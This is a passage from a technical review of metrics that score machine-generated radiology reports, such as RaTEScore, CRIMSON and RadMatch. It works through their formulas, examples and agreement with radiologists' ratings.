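Each edit lists the line, the proposed replacement and a reason, so a radiologist can accept or reject each correction without comparing the whole reports again. A developer can also sort the edits from thousands of reports and find, for instance, that lines about fractures are often wrong.

Huang and colleagues argue that the number of wrong lines reflects how long a radiologist would need to fix a report, while severity reflects the possible harm to the patient. They didn't time any radiologists, but the distinction is useful. Changing "left" to "right" takes a few seconds even when the error is dangerous, and a report with eight trivial errors can take longer to fix than to rewrite.

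Edits, unlike error counts, can be checked by applying them to the candidate and comparing the result with the reference. If the judge model has found every error, the corrected candidate should have the same content as the reference, and any error it missed will remain. When Huang and colleagues did this on ReFiSco-v1, BLEU-2 against the reference rose from 0.42 to 0.90 with GPT-4 and 0.91 with Claude 3 Opus. They used automatic metrics, and say that a radiologist should ideally have read the corrected reports.

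FineRadScore's explanations are weaker than its corrections. Radiologists who reviewed a sample of GPT-4's comments judged 72% of them accurate and 80% helpful. Some comments only stated that the line didn't match the reference, and others were correct but referred to the wrong line.

FineRadScore is worse at assigning error categories. On ReXVal, it never missed a category in which the radiologists had found an error, but assigning all six categories to every report would achieve the same result. Of the candidate reports in which FineRadScore reported a false finding, the radiologists had found one in only 33%. For omitted comparisons, the figure was 26%.

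## How RaTEScore compares medical terms

RaTEScore compares medical terms instead of looking for errors, so it avoids the problem of sorting errors into categories. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed it to recognise synonyms and negations without the cost of a large language model. The best score is 1.

### Tagging the terms

A small language model, the tagger, marks the medical terms in each sentence and gives each term one of five types.

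| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Anatomy | "lung" |
| Abnormality | "pleural effusion" in "small pleural effusion" |
| Non-abnormality | "pleural effusion" in "no evidence of pleural effusion" |
| Disease | "pneumonia" |
| Non-disease | "pneumonia" in "no pneumonia" |

An abnormality is something visible in the image, such as a mass or fluid, while a disease is a diagnosis. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, Zhao and colleagues class lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) as a disease, though a radiologist can see it on a scan.

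They trained the tagger on RaTE-NER, their own dataset of about 50,000 sentences, named after named entity recognition (NER), the usual term for this kind of tagging. People labelled the 13,235 sentences that came from hospital reports in the MIMIC-IV collection. The rest came from Radiopaedia, a website of radiology cases, and added rarer conditions. The researchers labelled the 3,529 Radiopaedia test sentences by hand. GPT-4 picked out the terms in the others, so RaTEScore, like GREEN, learned partly from GPT-4's answers. A program then dropped any term that wasn't close to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, and looked for words such as "no", "without" and "intact" to help decide whether each remaining term was negated.

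### From terms to a score

BioLORD-2023-C, an existing model that learned from medical terms and their definitions, turns each term into a vector. Zhao and colleagues chose it over four other models, three of which had trained on radiology text, because it gave the best agreement with radiologists' ratings. The program compares two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity:

cosine(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

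The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. "Lung" and "pulmonary" should score close to 1.

BioLORD receives only the term, without the sentence around it. "Pleural effusion" therefore gets the same vector whether it is reported as present or absent, and only the type differs.

The program pairs each term in one report with the term in the other report that has the highest cosine. The types play no part in this choice, but they affect what the pair is worth:

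similarity = cosine, if the two types are the same

similarity = p × cosine, if they differ

Here p is a penalty between 0 and 1. The program then takes a weighted mean over all the terms in one report:

S = sum of (W × similarity) / sum of W

W is a 5-by-5 table with a weight for every combination of two types. The order of the types matters, so a pair can have one weight in one direction and a different weight in the other. The program calculates S over the candidate's terms (call this C) and again over the reference's terms (R). C falls when the candidate contains something that the reference doesn't support, and R falls when the candidate leaves something out. The final score is their harmonic mean:

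RaTEScore = 2 × C × R / (C + R)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a candidate report that omits a lot scores low even if its few statements are correct.

Unlike the published formula, the scoring code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and programs, applies the penalty only when a negated type is paired with a positive one. A disease paired with an abnormality keeps its full cosine similarity. This rule seems better because one radiologist may write "pneumonia" where another writes "consolidation".

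### The fitted values

Zhao and colleagues fitted p and the 25 weights to radiologists' ratings of 80% of the pairs in their own benchmark, RaTE-Eval, and kept the other 20% for testing. They used a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a search method that tries many settings and concentrates on the regions where earlier ones did well. They also fitted a separate set of weights for long reports.

The paper prints only three of the weights, in an example about a Foley catheter, a tube that drains the bladder. The reference is "A Foley catheter is in situ" and the candidate is "A Foley catheter is not in place". The tagger marks "Foley catheter" as anatomy in both sentences, "in situ" as a non-abnormality and "not in place" as an abnormality. The cosines are 1 for the catheter and 0.83 for the other pair. The text gives p as 0.37, but the calculation uses 0.36:

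C = (0.91 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.83 × 0.36) / (0.91 + 0.94) = 0.644

R = (0.91 × 1 + 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.36) / (0.91 + 0.83) = 0.666

The harmonic mean of these is 0.655. The paper gives 0.676, which must be an error, because a mean can't be higher than both of the numbers it averages. Either way, the candidate gets about two-thirds of the maximum score despite stating the opposite of the reference, because both sentences mention a catheter.

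The weights exist because some terms matter more than others. Zhao and colleagues argue that a match between two abnormalities is much more important than a match between two normal findings, since readers assume that anything a report doesn't mention is normal. We can't tell from the three printed weights whether the fitted values agree, because those weights cover a pair of anatomical terms and a normal finding paired with an abnormal one in either order, but not two abnormalities or two normal findings.

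### An invented example

Suppose the reference contains "small left pleural effusion", and the tagger marks the whole phrase as one abnormality. One candidate has "no pleural effusion" instead, and another has "small right pleural effusion". The cosines below are invented, p is 0.37, and all weights are equal. The last column assumes that both reports also contain five other terms that match exactly.

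| Candidate | Invented cosine | Similarity after any penalty | Score with five other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No pleural effusion" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| "Small right pleural effusion" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The penalty lowers the score for denying the finding. Naming the wrong side barely lowers the score, because the two phrases differ by one word and describe the same condition. "Large left pleural effusion" would probably score about as well. GREEN would give both candidates 5 / 6 = 0.83, provided that the judge model classified each error as significant.

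The other terms dilute even the denial. With twenty exact matches instead of five, it would score 0.97.

Omitting the effusion lowers the score even less than denying it, although a doctor who relied on either report might leave the patient untreated. If a third candidate has the five matching terms and never mentions the effusion, C is 1. In the other direction, the method pairs the effusion with the nearest candidate term, because it cannot leave a term unmatched. If that term is "pneumothorax" in "no pneumothorax", with a cosine of 0.50, the penalty reduces the similarity to 0.185. R is then (5 + 0.185) / 6 = 0.86, and the final score is 0.93. If the nearest term were a positive finding with the same cosine, there would be no penalty and the score would be 0.96.

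### What the score leaves out

RaTEScore doesn't record which finding a location belongs to. For example, a reference might describe a consolidation in the left lung and a nodule in the right lung, and a candidate might swap them. If the tagger extracts "consolidation", "left lung", "nodule" and "right lung" as separate terms, every term has an identical match and the candidate scores 1, even though both findings are in the wrong lung. Whether the score falls depends on how the tagger splits the text into terms.

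*HARE* (Kim, Ong and colleagues, 2025) adapts RaTEScore's method to histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, and adds the relations between terms, which RaTEScore leaves out. For example, it extracts the relation between a diagnosis and the phrase "raises the possibility of". It then adds a score for matching relations to the score for matching terms. The older metric RadGraph already extracts relations from radiology reports.

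Several terms in one report can also match the same term in the other. If the reference describes two nodules and the candidate only one, both of the reference's "nodule" terms match the candidate's single "nodule" at full similarity. The score may drop a little because of the second nodule's location, but not because the nodule itself is missing.

RaTEScore does not produce a list of errors. A developer can print the pairs of terms and their similarities, which is why Zhao and colleagues call the metric explainable. But a low similarity might mean an omission, a false finding or an unusual synonym, and someone has to read the reports to find out which.

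Xu and colleagues describe RaTEScore as weighting terms by diagnostic importance, but the weights differ only between types of term. A tension pneumothorax and an old rib fracture get the same weight if the tagger marks both as abnormalities. RaTEScore therefore has no equivalent of GREEN's crude distinction between significant and insignificant errors.

The comparison depends on correct tags, and the tagger often gets them wrong. On the RaTE-NER test set, 56.7% of the terms it marked matched the labels (its precision), and it found 57.5% of the labelled terms, for an F1 (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.571. Four of the six alternatives that Zhao and colleagues tried had a higher F1, up to 0.610, though none had higher precision. Some of the tagger's errors may be disagreements with the labels about where a term begins and ends, which matter less here than a wrong type.

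If the tagger assigns the wrong type to a term, RaTEScore can miss a negation. In the invented example, marking the effusion in "no pleural effusion" as an abnormality would raise the similarity from 0.30 to 0.80. But the same tagger labels both reports, so a mistake it makes in both often cancels out. Mistakes should do the most harm when the two reports describe the same thing in different words, which is the case RaTEScore was designed to handle.

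### Cost, repeatability and reach

The tagger has 184 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for GREEN, according to Hugging Face's *RaTE-NER-Deberta* page. Zhao and colleagues trained it on a single consumer graphics card. Xu and colleagues timed the metrics in their toolkit, which ranged from 0.09 milliseconds per report for BLEU to about 2,200 for GREEN. RaTEScore should run much faster than GREEN because its models are so much smaller. That makes it practical to score every report in a large test set many times during a generator's development, and no report has to leave the hospital.

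RaTEScore should also give the same two reports the same score every time, because the tagger takes the highest-scoring label for each piece of text, without random sampling, and the rest is arithmetic. A company can't withdraw the models from someone who has downloaded them, whereas FineRadScore's judge models were withdrawn. But according to *RaTEScore*, the software's PyPI page, users can replace BioLORD with another model. That would produce different cosines, so their scores would not be comparable with those computed using BioLORD.

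The hospital reports in RaTE-NER cover more than twenty parts of the body, from the brain to the bladder, and nine imaging modalities: X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound, mammography, fluoroscopy (a moving X-ray) and three techniques for imaging blood vessels. RaTEScore is therefore more likely than GREEN to work on abdominal CT, although Xu and colleagues list it in their toolkit as a metric for chest X-rays only.

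### RaTE-Eval

ReXVal contains only chest X-ray reports, so Zhao and colleagues needed other ratings to test RaTEScore's full range. They built RaTE-Eval from MIMIC-IV reports, which they divided into 49 groups by modality and body part. Its largest part has 2,215 pairs of sentences. For each pair, two radiologists with more than five years' experience counted the errors, using ReXVal's six categories, and the number of errors that would have been possible. The rating is the number of errors found divided by the number possible.

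The division corrects for length. In ReXVal, reports of fewer than ten words usually had no errors, while those of more than 25 words averaged more than three. Zhao and colleagues compare a short report about the position of a breathing tube with a long one about the heart, lungs and a catheter. Both averaged 1.33 errors, though the long one contained much more that could be wrong.

Counting every error in a whole paragraph is hard, so radiologists instead rated 1,856 pairs of paragraphs from 0 to 5 by the approximate share of correct diagnoses. A third portion tests whether a metric scores a rewrite with synonyms higher than one with the opposite meaning, using 847 reports that a language model rewrote both ways.

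RaTE-Eval favours RaTEScore in two ways. As in ReXVal, the candidates were selected from real reports using several metrics, and here one of them was RaTEScore. RaTEScore's weights also came from ratings by the same radiologists under the same rules, an advantage that BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph didn't have.

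## How CRIMSON and RadMatch match findings and weigh their severity

GREEN has only two levels of importance, and FineRadScore has four but assumes that every patient is in intensive care. CRIMSON (published in March 2026) and RadMatch (September 2026) also use four levels, with detailed rules for assigning them. In both, the judge model can take into account why the doctor ordered the examination.

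Both scorers list the findings in each report and identify which ones match. CRIMSON then calculates a score of at most 1, and RadMatch counts the significant errors.

### CRIMSON's weights

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge model. The model lists the abnormal findings in each report and weights each one by how urgently a doctor would need to act on it. *CRIMSON* leaves out normal findings because radiologists differ in how many they write down.

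| Level | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate pleural effusion, consolidation |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Extra rib at the base of the neck, correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Worn spine, winding aorta |

Baharoon and colleagues adapted these levels from ReFiSco's severity scale with the help of chest radiologists. The lowest level has a weight of 0 because some radiologists mention a worn spine and others don't, so leaving it out shows little about the generator.

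The score also depends on the patient's age and the indication, if the judge model has them. Calcium deposits in the aorta are expected at 75, so there is no penalty for omitting them. In a 25-year-old they may need investigation, so the penalty can be as large as for omitting a nodule.

According to rajpurkarlab's *CRIMSON*, the guide that comes with the code, a user can score two reports without giving the patient's age or indication. The software's default judge model is a version of Google's MedGemma, not GPT-5.2. Baharoon and colleagues trained it on GPT-5's answers for 140,000 pairs of reports so that hospitals could run it on their own computers. Two papers that report CRIMSON scores may therefore have used different judge models and given them different information about the patients.

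An abnormal finding that appears in only one report is either a false finding or an omission. If both reports contain it, the judge model checks for eight kinds of attribute error. Six concern location, severity or extent, appearance, measurements, certainty, and comparison with earlier images. The other two are underinterpreting and overinterpreting the finding.

An attribute error is significant, with a penalty of 0.5, if it could change the patient's treatment. Otherwise it is negligible and has no penalty. Naming the wrong lung or writing "small" instead of "large" is significant. Writing "apical" instead of "lateral" within the same lobe is negligible, as is writing "small" instead of "tiny".

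### How CRIMSON calculates the score

A matched finding earns credit for the candidate. If w is the finding's weight and p is the sum of its attribute penalties, then

credit = w × w / (w + p)

With no penalties, the credit equals the weight. The program adds up the credit for all matched findings (C), the weights of the false findings (E) and the weights of all the abnormal findings in the reference (W):

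S = (C − E) / W

If S is 0 or more, it is the final score. If S is negative, the program replaces it:

score = −A / (1 + A), where A = E − C

This keeps the score above -1 however many false findings a candidate contains. Omissions have no separate term, but they lower the score because W includes their weight but C doesn't.

Suppose the reference contains a pneumothorax (weight 1.0) and a moderate left pleural effusion (0.5), so W is 1.5. The candidate correctly includes the effusion, omits the pneumothorax and adds a nodule that is not in the reference (0.5). C and E are then both 0.5, and the score is 0.

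If the candidate also puts the effusion on the right, the penalty halves the credit:

C = 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25

The false nodule now outweighs the credit by 0.25, and the score is −0.25 / 1.25 = −0.20.

A report that states only normal findings also scores 0 here, because it earns no credit and contains no false findings. Baharoon and colleagues chose this zero point because they assume a radiologist starts from a normal template and adds abnormalities. They argue that a report with a negative score would probably take more work to correct than the template would, though they didn't time any radiologists.

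References with no weighted findings need a separate rule because W would be 0. In that case, a candidate scores 1 if it has no weighted false findings either. If it falsely reports a nodule in a normal chest, it scores −0.5 / 1.5 = −0.33.

The attribute penalty is the same size for every finding, so the most urgent findings lose the smallest share of their credit. One significant attribute error removes a third of the credit for an urgent finding, half for an actionable one, and two-thirds for one that needs no action. If a tension pneumothorax is the only abnormality, a candidate report that puts it on the wrong side still scores 0.67. If the judge model counted the same mistake as an omission plus a false finding, the report would score -0.50.

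Negative scores are also hard to compare between patients, because the formula divides by W only for scores above zero. If a reference has many abnormalities and a W of 5, and a candidate's false findings outweigh its credit by 1, S is -0.20 but the final score is -0.50. If a second patient's W is 0.5 and the false findings outweigh the credit by 0.5, S is -1 but the final score is -0.33. The first candidate therefore ranks higher on S but lower on the final score. The rescaling preserves order only among candidates that share a reference, although Baharoon and colleagues write that it preserves the order of reports. This problem affects the average over a test set, which developers usually report.

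### Following one finding through RadMatch

CRIMSON uses GPT-5.2 to extract, match and grade findings in a single call. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) object that no program checks the result, so a finding can go missing unnoticed. They split the work into separate calls and use Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, which runs on two consumer graphics cards, as the judge.

In their main example, a doctor wants to rule out a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. The findings in the reference report are no embolism, moderate pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung tissue), moderate effusions on both sides, a mildly enlarged heart and wear in the spine. The effusions show how each stage works.

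In the extraction stage, the judge model reads each report separately, so the wording of one can't affect how it reads the other. It writes a record for every finding, normal or abnormal. The record for the effusions contains the text, the status (abnormal), the side (bilateral), any comparison with earlier images, any measurements, and a tier of clinical significance.

| Tier | What the finding calls for | Example |
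|---|---|---|
| Critical | Telling the doctor within minutes | Pneumothorax |
| Urgent | Attention within hours or days | Pulmonary edema |
| Notable | Follow-up, further tests or treatment | Moderate pleural effusion |
| Routine | Nothing | Worn spine |

Corbière and colleagues adapted the tiers from the ACR's guidance on which findings need action. The tier of a normal finding depends on what the doctor wanted to find out. In this example, "no pulmonary embolism" is critical because the doctor asked about one. "No pneumothorax" is critical after an injury but routine at a general check-up.

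The candidate report describes a small right effusion and a moderate left one in a single sentence, and the judge model writes a separate record for each.

In the matching stage, the judge model receives both lists of findings and groups the ones that describe the same thing. Several findings can match one, so the bilateral effusions match both the right effusion and the left. A scorer that allowed only one match per finding would leave one effusion unmatched and might count it as a false finding.

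Findings can match even if the two reports describe them differently. For example, "no pulmonary edema" in the candidate report matches moderate edema in the reference and counts as one contradiction. A finding on the wrong side also matches its counterpart. GREEN's prompt doesn't specify whether the judge model should count a misplaced finding as one error or two, but Corbière and colleagues' instructions do. Under their instructions, a negative statement also rules out only what it names, so "no bowel obstruction" doesn't contradict an inflamed bowel.

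A program then checks that every finding is either matched or listed as unmatched. If one is missing, the program repeats the call up to twice. This check can't detect matches that make no medical sense or findings that the judge model failed to extract.

In the grading stage, RadMatch compares ten attributes. Fixed rules handle some of them, and the judge model handles the rest.

| Attribute | Who grades it | Example of a major difference |
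|---|---|---|
| Status | Rule | "Effusion" and "no effusion" |
| Laterality | Rule | Left and right |
| Comparison | Rule and judge model | "Stable" and "worsening" |
| Measurement | Rule and judge model | Lung nodule of 7 mm and one of 5 mm |
| Location | Judge model | Nodule in different lobes |
| Extent | Judge model | One metastasis and several |
| Grade | Judge model | "Mild" and "severe" |
| Appearance | Judge model | Smooth mass and spiky mass |
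| Diagnosis | Judge model | Collapsed lung tissue and pneumonia |
| Certainty | Judge model | "Possible rib fracture" and "rib fracture" |

A difference is major if it would change the patient's care, and minor otherwise. Under the rules, the effusions have no error of status or side, because a right and a left effusion together are bilateral. They differ only in the size of the right effusion, which is small in the candidate and moderate in the reference. Under the instructions, a one-step difference in size is minor.

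Each match or unmatched finding receives one of five verdicts. A match is correct if it has no differences and partial if it has only minor ones. It is incorrect if it has a major difference or if the two reports hedge a critical finding differently. An unmatched finding is missing if it comes from the reference and spurious if it comes from the candidate. The effusions are a partial match, which doesn't count as an error.

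If the candidate had mentioned only the right effusion, the laterality rule would have made the match incorrect. Denying the effusions would also have made the match incorrect, and if the candidate had left them out, they would have been counted as missing. Each of these would have added one error.

CRIMSON and RadMatch can grade the same measurement error very differently under their written rules, although both teams cite the same guideline on lung nodules. Suppose the reference report describes a 7 mm lung nodule and the candidate report gives its size as 5 mm. RadMatch treats this error as major because the sizes fall on either side of 6 mm, below which a nodule usually needs no follow-up. CRIMSON treats it as negligible because the sizes differ by only 2 mm, and for nodules of 6 mm or more the difference has to exceed 4 mm to count.

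### RadMatch's error count

RadMatch's main result is the number of significant errors, which Corbière and colleagues call sER. An error on a matched finding takes the highest tier on either side of the match:

tier of the error = highest tier among the reference finding and its matches

sER = number of errors in the critical, urgent and notable tiers

Using the higher tier matters when a candidate denies a serious finding. "No pulmonary edema" is routine on its own, but if the reference reports edema, which is urgent, denying it is an urgent error.

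The example candidate has three significant errors: it wrongly rules out edema, leaves out "no pulmonary embolism" and includes a false finding of pneumonia. The reports also differ on whether the wear in the spine is stable or worsening. The difference is major, but both findings are routine, so it appears only in a second count that includes all errors. CRIMSON would not count the missing embolism statement, the only critical error in the report, because it ignores normal findings.

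RadMatch doesn't count an error when a candidate report omits routine normal statements or adds normal statements of its own, unless the added statements contradict the reference.

Within sER, though, a critical error counts no more than a notable one. The table uses the earlier reference report with a pneumothorax and a moderate left effusion, assuming that GREEN's judge model labels every error significant and doesn't count a misplaced effusion as a match.

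| Candidate | CRIMSON | RadMatch's sER | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion correct, pneumothorax omitted, nodule invented | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| The same, but with the effusion on the wrong side | -0.20 | 3 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax correct, effusion omitted, nodule invented | 0.33 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Only normal findings | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Only CRIMSON ranks the candidate that found the pneumothorax above the one that found the effusion. A developer using RadMatch would have to look at a separate figure, the share of critical and urgent findings that the candidate reports without a major error. This share is 100% for the candidate that found the pneumothorax and 0% for the others.

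The number of errors RadMatch finds also depends on the judge model. On ReXVal, it averaged 1.46 errors per report with Gemma 4 31B, 1.41 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.62 with GPT-4.1, although all three agreed with the radiologists about equally well. The scorer has also changed since its first version, *RadMatch* (2026), whose abstract lists seven attributes instead of ten and calls the main result the actionable-error count. Corbière and colleagues recommend publishing the version and the judge model with every score.

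### What radiologists thought of RadMatch's decisions

RadMatch stores every decision, so radiologists can check its reasoning as well as its totals. Corbière and colleagues asked three radiologists to review 20 studies each, 60 in total: 24 chest CTs, 24 CTs of the abdomen and pelvis, and 12 chest X-rays. The candidate reports came from 13 generators and six normal templates. The radiologists confirmed or corrected RadMatch's decision on each of 1,091 items.

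They confirmed 98.5% of the matching decisions, 93.6% of the errors RadMatch had counted, and 99.4% of its decisions that there was no error.

These figures are high partly because of how the review worked. The radiologists saw RadMatch's answer before giving their own, which makes agreement easier, and only one radiologist reviewed each study. The matching figure also includes findings with no counterpart in the other report, and many of these must have been easy to recognise.

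The 93.6% covers errors of any importance, but the main score depends on which errors are significant. The radiologists disagreed with RadMatch's labels more often on significance. Of the 100 errors labelled significant, they kept 75, lowered 21 to insignificant and rejected 4. They also raised 10 insignificant errors to significant and found 3 significant errors that RadMatch had missed. RadMatch had therefore correctly labelled 75 of the 88 errors (85%) that the radiologists considered significant.

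RadMatch was weakest at deciding how much a difference between matched findings mattered. The radiologists changed 12 of the 44 attribute grades that it had marked as minor or major. But mistakes in opposite directions partly cancelled out, and RadMatch's count of significant errors was within one of the corrected count in 53 of the 60 studies.

The audit provides less evidence about chest X-rays, which supplied only 97 of the 1,091 items. The radiologists confirmed 90.6% of the errors counted in those items and upheld 9 of RadMatch's 11 "significant" ratings.

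### Would a single call do as well?

Corbière and colleagues tested whether all these stages were necessary. They gave Gemma 4 31B the two reports and asked it to count the clinically significant errors in one call.

The single call agreed with radiologists about as well as RadMatch did. On ReXVal, Kendall's tau was 0.81 for the single call and 0.79 for RadMatch. On RadEvalExpert, Corbière and colleagues' name for the 208 studies that Xu and colleagues had collected, it was 0.56 and 0.52. Corbière and colleagues also used MetricEval-BodyCT, their own set of 300 candidate reports for CT scans of the chest and abdomen. On this set, tau for significant errors was 0.42 for the single call and 0.45 for RadMatch, but for all errors the single call did clearly better, with 0.66 against 0.53.

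So dividing the work into stages doesn't make the ranking of reports more accurate, but it does seem to help the judge model separate significant errors from trivial ones. The table gives the average number of errors per report. RadPref is a set of 200 candidate chest X-ray reports that Baharoon and colleagues built to test CRIMSON.

| Dataset | Radiologists, significant errors | Radiologists, all errors | Single call | RadMatch's sER |
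|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 1.17 | 1.64 | 1.69 | 1.17 |
| RadEvalExpert | 3.94 | 4.67 | 3.43 | 2.18 |
| RadPref | 1.36 | 2.64 | 2.29 | 1.40 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 0.77 | 2.64 | 2.40 | 1.15 |

The single call was asked to count significant errors, but on three of the four datasets it returned a number close to the total number of errors. On the CT reports, its counts correlated with the radiologists' counts of insignificant errors (tau 0.46) at least as closely as with their counts of significant ones (0.42). RadMatch's counts correlated weakly with the insignificant errors (0.17) and more closely with the significant ones (0.45). The exception was RadEvalExpert, where RadMatch found barely half of the significant errors and the single call came closer to the radiologists' count.

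The stages also record every decision, whereas the single call returned only a number. A developer who sees an sER of 3 can see which findings caused it and whether the generator tends to omit findings or report ones that aren't there. A radiologist who disagrees with one decision can correct it and recalculate the score.

Corbière and colleagues didn't test a single call that listed errors before counting them. GREEN and CRIMSON both produce lists in one call, and Wang and colleagues found that listing the differences first made GPT-4's counts more accurate. A single prompt that asked for the list first and included the rules for significance might provide much of the same benefit, but it would still lack the check that every finding has a place in the record.

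Separate stages can also introduce errors. Corbière and colleagues examined the 20 ReXVal pairs on which RadMatch, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge model, disagreed most with the radiologists. RadMatch had counted too many errors in eleven of them. In four, the main cause was that it had split one clinical judgement into several findings. Gemma 4 31B picked these causes from a fixed list, so they are only a rough guide.

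RadMatch is also slow. Scoring one pair at a time, it needs three or four calls and 7 to 13 seconds for a typical pair of chest X-ray reports, and about 50 seconds for a pair of CT reports. Running 32 pairs at once reduces the average time per pair to 0.6 seconds on ReXVal and 4 seconds on the CT reports.

RadMatch scores chest X-ray reports very consistently. Corbière and colleagues ran it four times on ReXVal and got the same number of errors every time for 99.5% of the report pairs. CRIMSON gave the same score in all five runs for 62% of the pairs. The two scorers used different judge models, and RadMatch's whole numbers are less likely to change than CRIMSON's fractions, so the stages may not explain the difference. On CT reports, RadMatch's figure fell to 76% and CRIMSON's to 19%.

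### Other approaches

*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes RadFact, which uses a language model to judge whether each sentence in one report follows from the other report. Precision is the share of candidate sentences that the reference supports, and recall is the share of reference sentences that the candidate supports. RadFact can handle any statement, including ones outside the six error categories, but it doesn't identify an error's type or severity.

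*CLEAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns each report into a table of 13 conditions, such as pneumonia and fracture. If both reports say a condition is present, the scorer compares what they say about its location, its severity, whether it is new, how it has changed, and what follow-up is recommended. CRIMSON and RadMatch don't grade recommendations, but they can assess findings outside CLEAR's 13 conditions.

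The scorer in *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) marks each error in the text as critical, significant or insignificant. Unlike in RadMatch, "critical" errors in this scheme are contradictions within a report that make it hard to trust.

GEMA-Score divides the evaluation among several language-model agents. They compare the diagnosis, location, severity and certainty of findings, and a separate agent grades the report's completeness, readability and use of medical terms. Baharoon and colleagues list it among the scorers that don't distinguish several levels of clinical severity.

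RadReason and ReFINE both train the judge model to give several sub-scores. RadReason uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers during training, and its judge model produces a written explanation for each of six sub-scores. ReFINE trains its judge model on pairs of better and worse reports that GPT-4 wrote and scored, and developers can choose the criteria before training.

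## How closely the scores agree with radiologists

Most of the scorers have a published result on ReXVal, the 200 pairs of reports in which six radiologists counted errors. Kendall's tau ranges from 0.53 to 0.79, but some scorers only count errors, while others give a score that also depends on how much the candidate report got right.

| What the scorer produces | What the radiologists produced | Kendall's tau |
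|---|---|---|
| RaTEScore (0 to 1) | Error counts | 0.527 |
| GREEN score (0 to 1) | Total errors | 0.63 |
| FineRadScore, sum of severity numbers | Error counts | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| CheXprompt error count | Total errors | 0.76 |
| GREEN error count | Total errors | 0.79 |
| RadMatch, count of all errors | Total errors | 0.79 |

Ostmeier and colleagues measured the two GREEN figures and the CheXprompt figure. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also reported a figure above 0.75 for CheXprompt. Each of the other figures comes from the team that built the scorer.

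The scores in the last three rows are too close to rank. The 95% confidence intervals, which show how much a result might change with another sample of reports, are 0.70 to 0.80 for CheXprompt, 0.74 to 0.83 for GREEN's error count and 0.73 to 0.84 for RadMatch. All three are clearly better than the older metrics. In Ostmeier and colleagues' test, BLEU reached 0.35, BERTScore 0.49 and RadCliQ 0.61.

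### Scores and error counts

GREEN appears twice in the table because the same model gives both a score and an error count. The count agrees much better with the radiologists because they also counted errors.

On ReXVal, RadMatch's error count agrees with radiologists as closely as that of GREEN, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, with both reaching 0.79. Corbière and colleagues conclude that RadMatch agrees more closely than previous published metrics, but they compare its error count with GREEN's 0.63, which is not for an error count.

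CRIMSON's results need a separate table because Baharoon and colleagues used only the clinically significant errors. They also split the 200 candidates into four groups of 50, by the older metric that had selected each one.

| Output | CheXbert group | BERTScore group | RadGraph group | BLEU group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| GREEN score | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
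| CRIMSON score | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| GREEN error count | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| CRIMSON error count | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| CRIMSON error count, weighted by severity | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The CRIMSON score agrees with radiologists better than the GREEN score does in two of the four groups and worse in the other two. GREEN's plain error count agrees better than the CRIMSON score in all four. CRIMSON's severity weights seem to help, since the weighted count agrees better than the unweighted one in every group. Agreement drops in the next step, when the program turns the errors into a score between -1 and 1.

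Each group has only 50 candidates, so small differences mean little. For example, the confidence interval for CRIMSON's 0.61 runs from 0.45 to 0.75. GREEN's error count has identical results and confidence intervals in the CheXbert and RadGraph groups, so one set may be a copying error.

Corbière and colleagues report 0.73 to 0.77 for RadMatch on these four groups, against "at most 0.71" for the best earlier metric. They again compare a count with a score. CRIMSON's weighted count did slightly better than RadMatch, at 0.77 to 0.80.

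Error counts lose their advantage when radiologists rate reports instead of counting errors. Bologna and colleagues ran GREEN's prompt with three recent judge models on the paragraphs in RaTE-Eval, which radiologists had rated by the share of correct diagnoses. Tau with these ratings was 0.34 to 0.43 for the score and 0.19 to 0.25 for the error count. The count doesn't adjust for length, and two errors make up a larger share of a short report than of a long one.

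Developers should use a count to find out how many corrections a report needs and a score to find out how much of it is right. A paper that compares scorers should give both outputs for any scorer that produces both.

### How closely radiologists agree with one another

Several teams say their scorer agrees with radiologists about as well as radiologists agree with one another. But published figures for agreement among radiologists on ReXVal range from 0.41 to 0.82.

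The lowest figures for agreement among radiologists are in the text of the GREEN paper, which calls GREEN's 0.63 competitive with the radiologists' range of 0.48 to 0.64. But that range comes from a chart of error counts broken down by type, while GREEN's 0.63 is for total errors. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the range in the same chart as 0.41 to 0.60.) Two radiologists can find the same three errors but sort them into different categories, so they agree on the total but not on the count for each type. For total errors, the paper's results table gives an inter-expert agreement of 0.81. The GREEN score falls well short of that, but the GREEN error count comes close.

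Wang and colleagues compared each radiologist with the other five taken together and found values from 0.735 to 0.825. Ostmeier and colleagues' figure of 0.81 lies within this range, so they probably calculated it in a similar way. Corbière and colleagues compare RadMatch with the same 0.81. About 0.8 is therefore the right figure to compare a scorer with for total errors on ReXVal.

In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-4 tied with the lowest-scoring of the six radiologists (0.7348 and 0.7352, respectively), although they write that it did better than one of them.

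Zambrano Chaves and colleagues made a stricter comparison, using the size of the error counts as well as their order. They left out one radiologist at a time and measured how far that radiologist's total was from the average of the other five. The mean difference was 0.71 errors per report. CheXprompt, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge model, differed from the same averages by a mean of 0.55. It was closer than the radiologist in three of the six comparisons and not significantly different in the other three.

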